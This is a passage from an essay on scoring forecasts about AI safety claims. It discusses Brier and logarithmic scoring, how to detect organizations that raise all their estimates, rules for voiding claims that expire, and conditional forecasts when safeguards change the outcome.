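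The Brier score can also favor an author who dismisses rare events. Suppose that one of 100 forecast serious incidents happens. An author who gave every incident a zero chance scores 0.010. A second author gave 30 percent to ten of them, including the one that happened, and 5 percent to the rest. She scores 0.015, which is worse, although only her forecasts would have helped anyone prepare. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about a forecaster whose only mistake is missing World War III. A logarithmic score penalizes an author by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the first author's penalty would be infinite. A simpler remedy is to show each author's average score alongside a list of the serious events that happened after she had judged them very unlikely.

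After missing a serious threat, an organization may just raise all its estimates. Tetlock and Mellers describe this as shifting the threshold for crying wolf, which catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. Scorers can detect it by checking discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate models that later cause trouble from those that don't. If a developer has learned something, its estimates will rise mainly for the first group.

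### Claims that expire or change their own outcome

Many safety claims will never get a clear result. Anthropic published at least four system cards between June and September 2026, so everyone may well lose interest in testing a one-year claim about a particular model before the year is up. If the developer of Model X replaced it in January, the outside team might never attempt the practice break-in. The claim would then be neither true nor false, so the fair course is to record it as void.

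The developer has to write the rules for voiding a claim in advance. If it could void claims afterwards, it could remove three of the five failures from the record of 15 true claims out of 20. That would leave 15 out of 17, or 88 percent, which looks like perfect calibration. Publishing the number of void claims, with the reason for each, makes this harder to hide. Shorter deadlines also help, as does keeping a copy of the old model so that it can still be tested.

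Safeguards can also make a label hard to check. If the evaluator's estimate of 30 to 40 percent persuades the developer to restrict Model X, and no customer then uses it for a break-in, her warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, quotes analysts who make a similar objection to scoring intelligence. They say that when a forecast event doesn't happen, the forecast could have been either accurate or inaccurate. They also argue that by the time an analyst is confident in a warning, it is too late for anyone to act on it.

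This objection doesn't apply to every claim. The forecast about the practice break-in concerns a version of Model X with its refusals turned off, so new safeguards on the public version would not affect the result. For claims about actual use, an author can make the forecast conditional: "If the safeguards stay as they are on January 1, there is a 20 percent chance of a confirmed break-in by July 1." If the developer strengthens the safeguards in February, the scorer voids the forecast. But the developer will tend to act on the most alarming forecasts, so those left to score will mostly be about smaller dangers. A good record on those may not carry over to the large ones.
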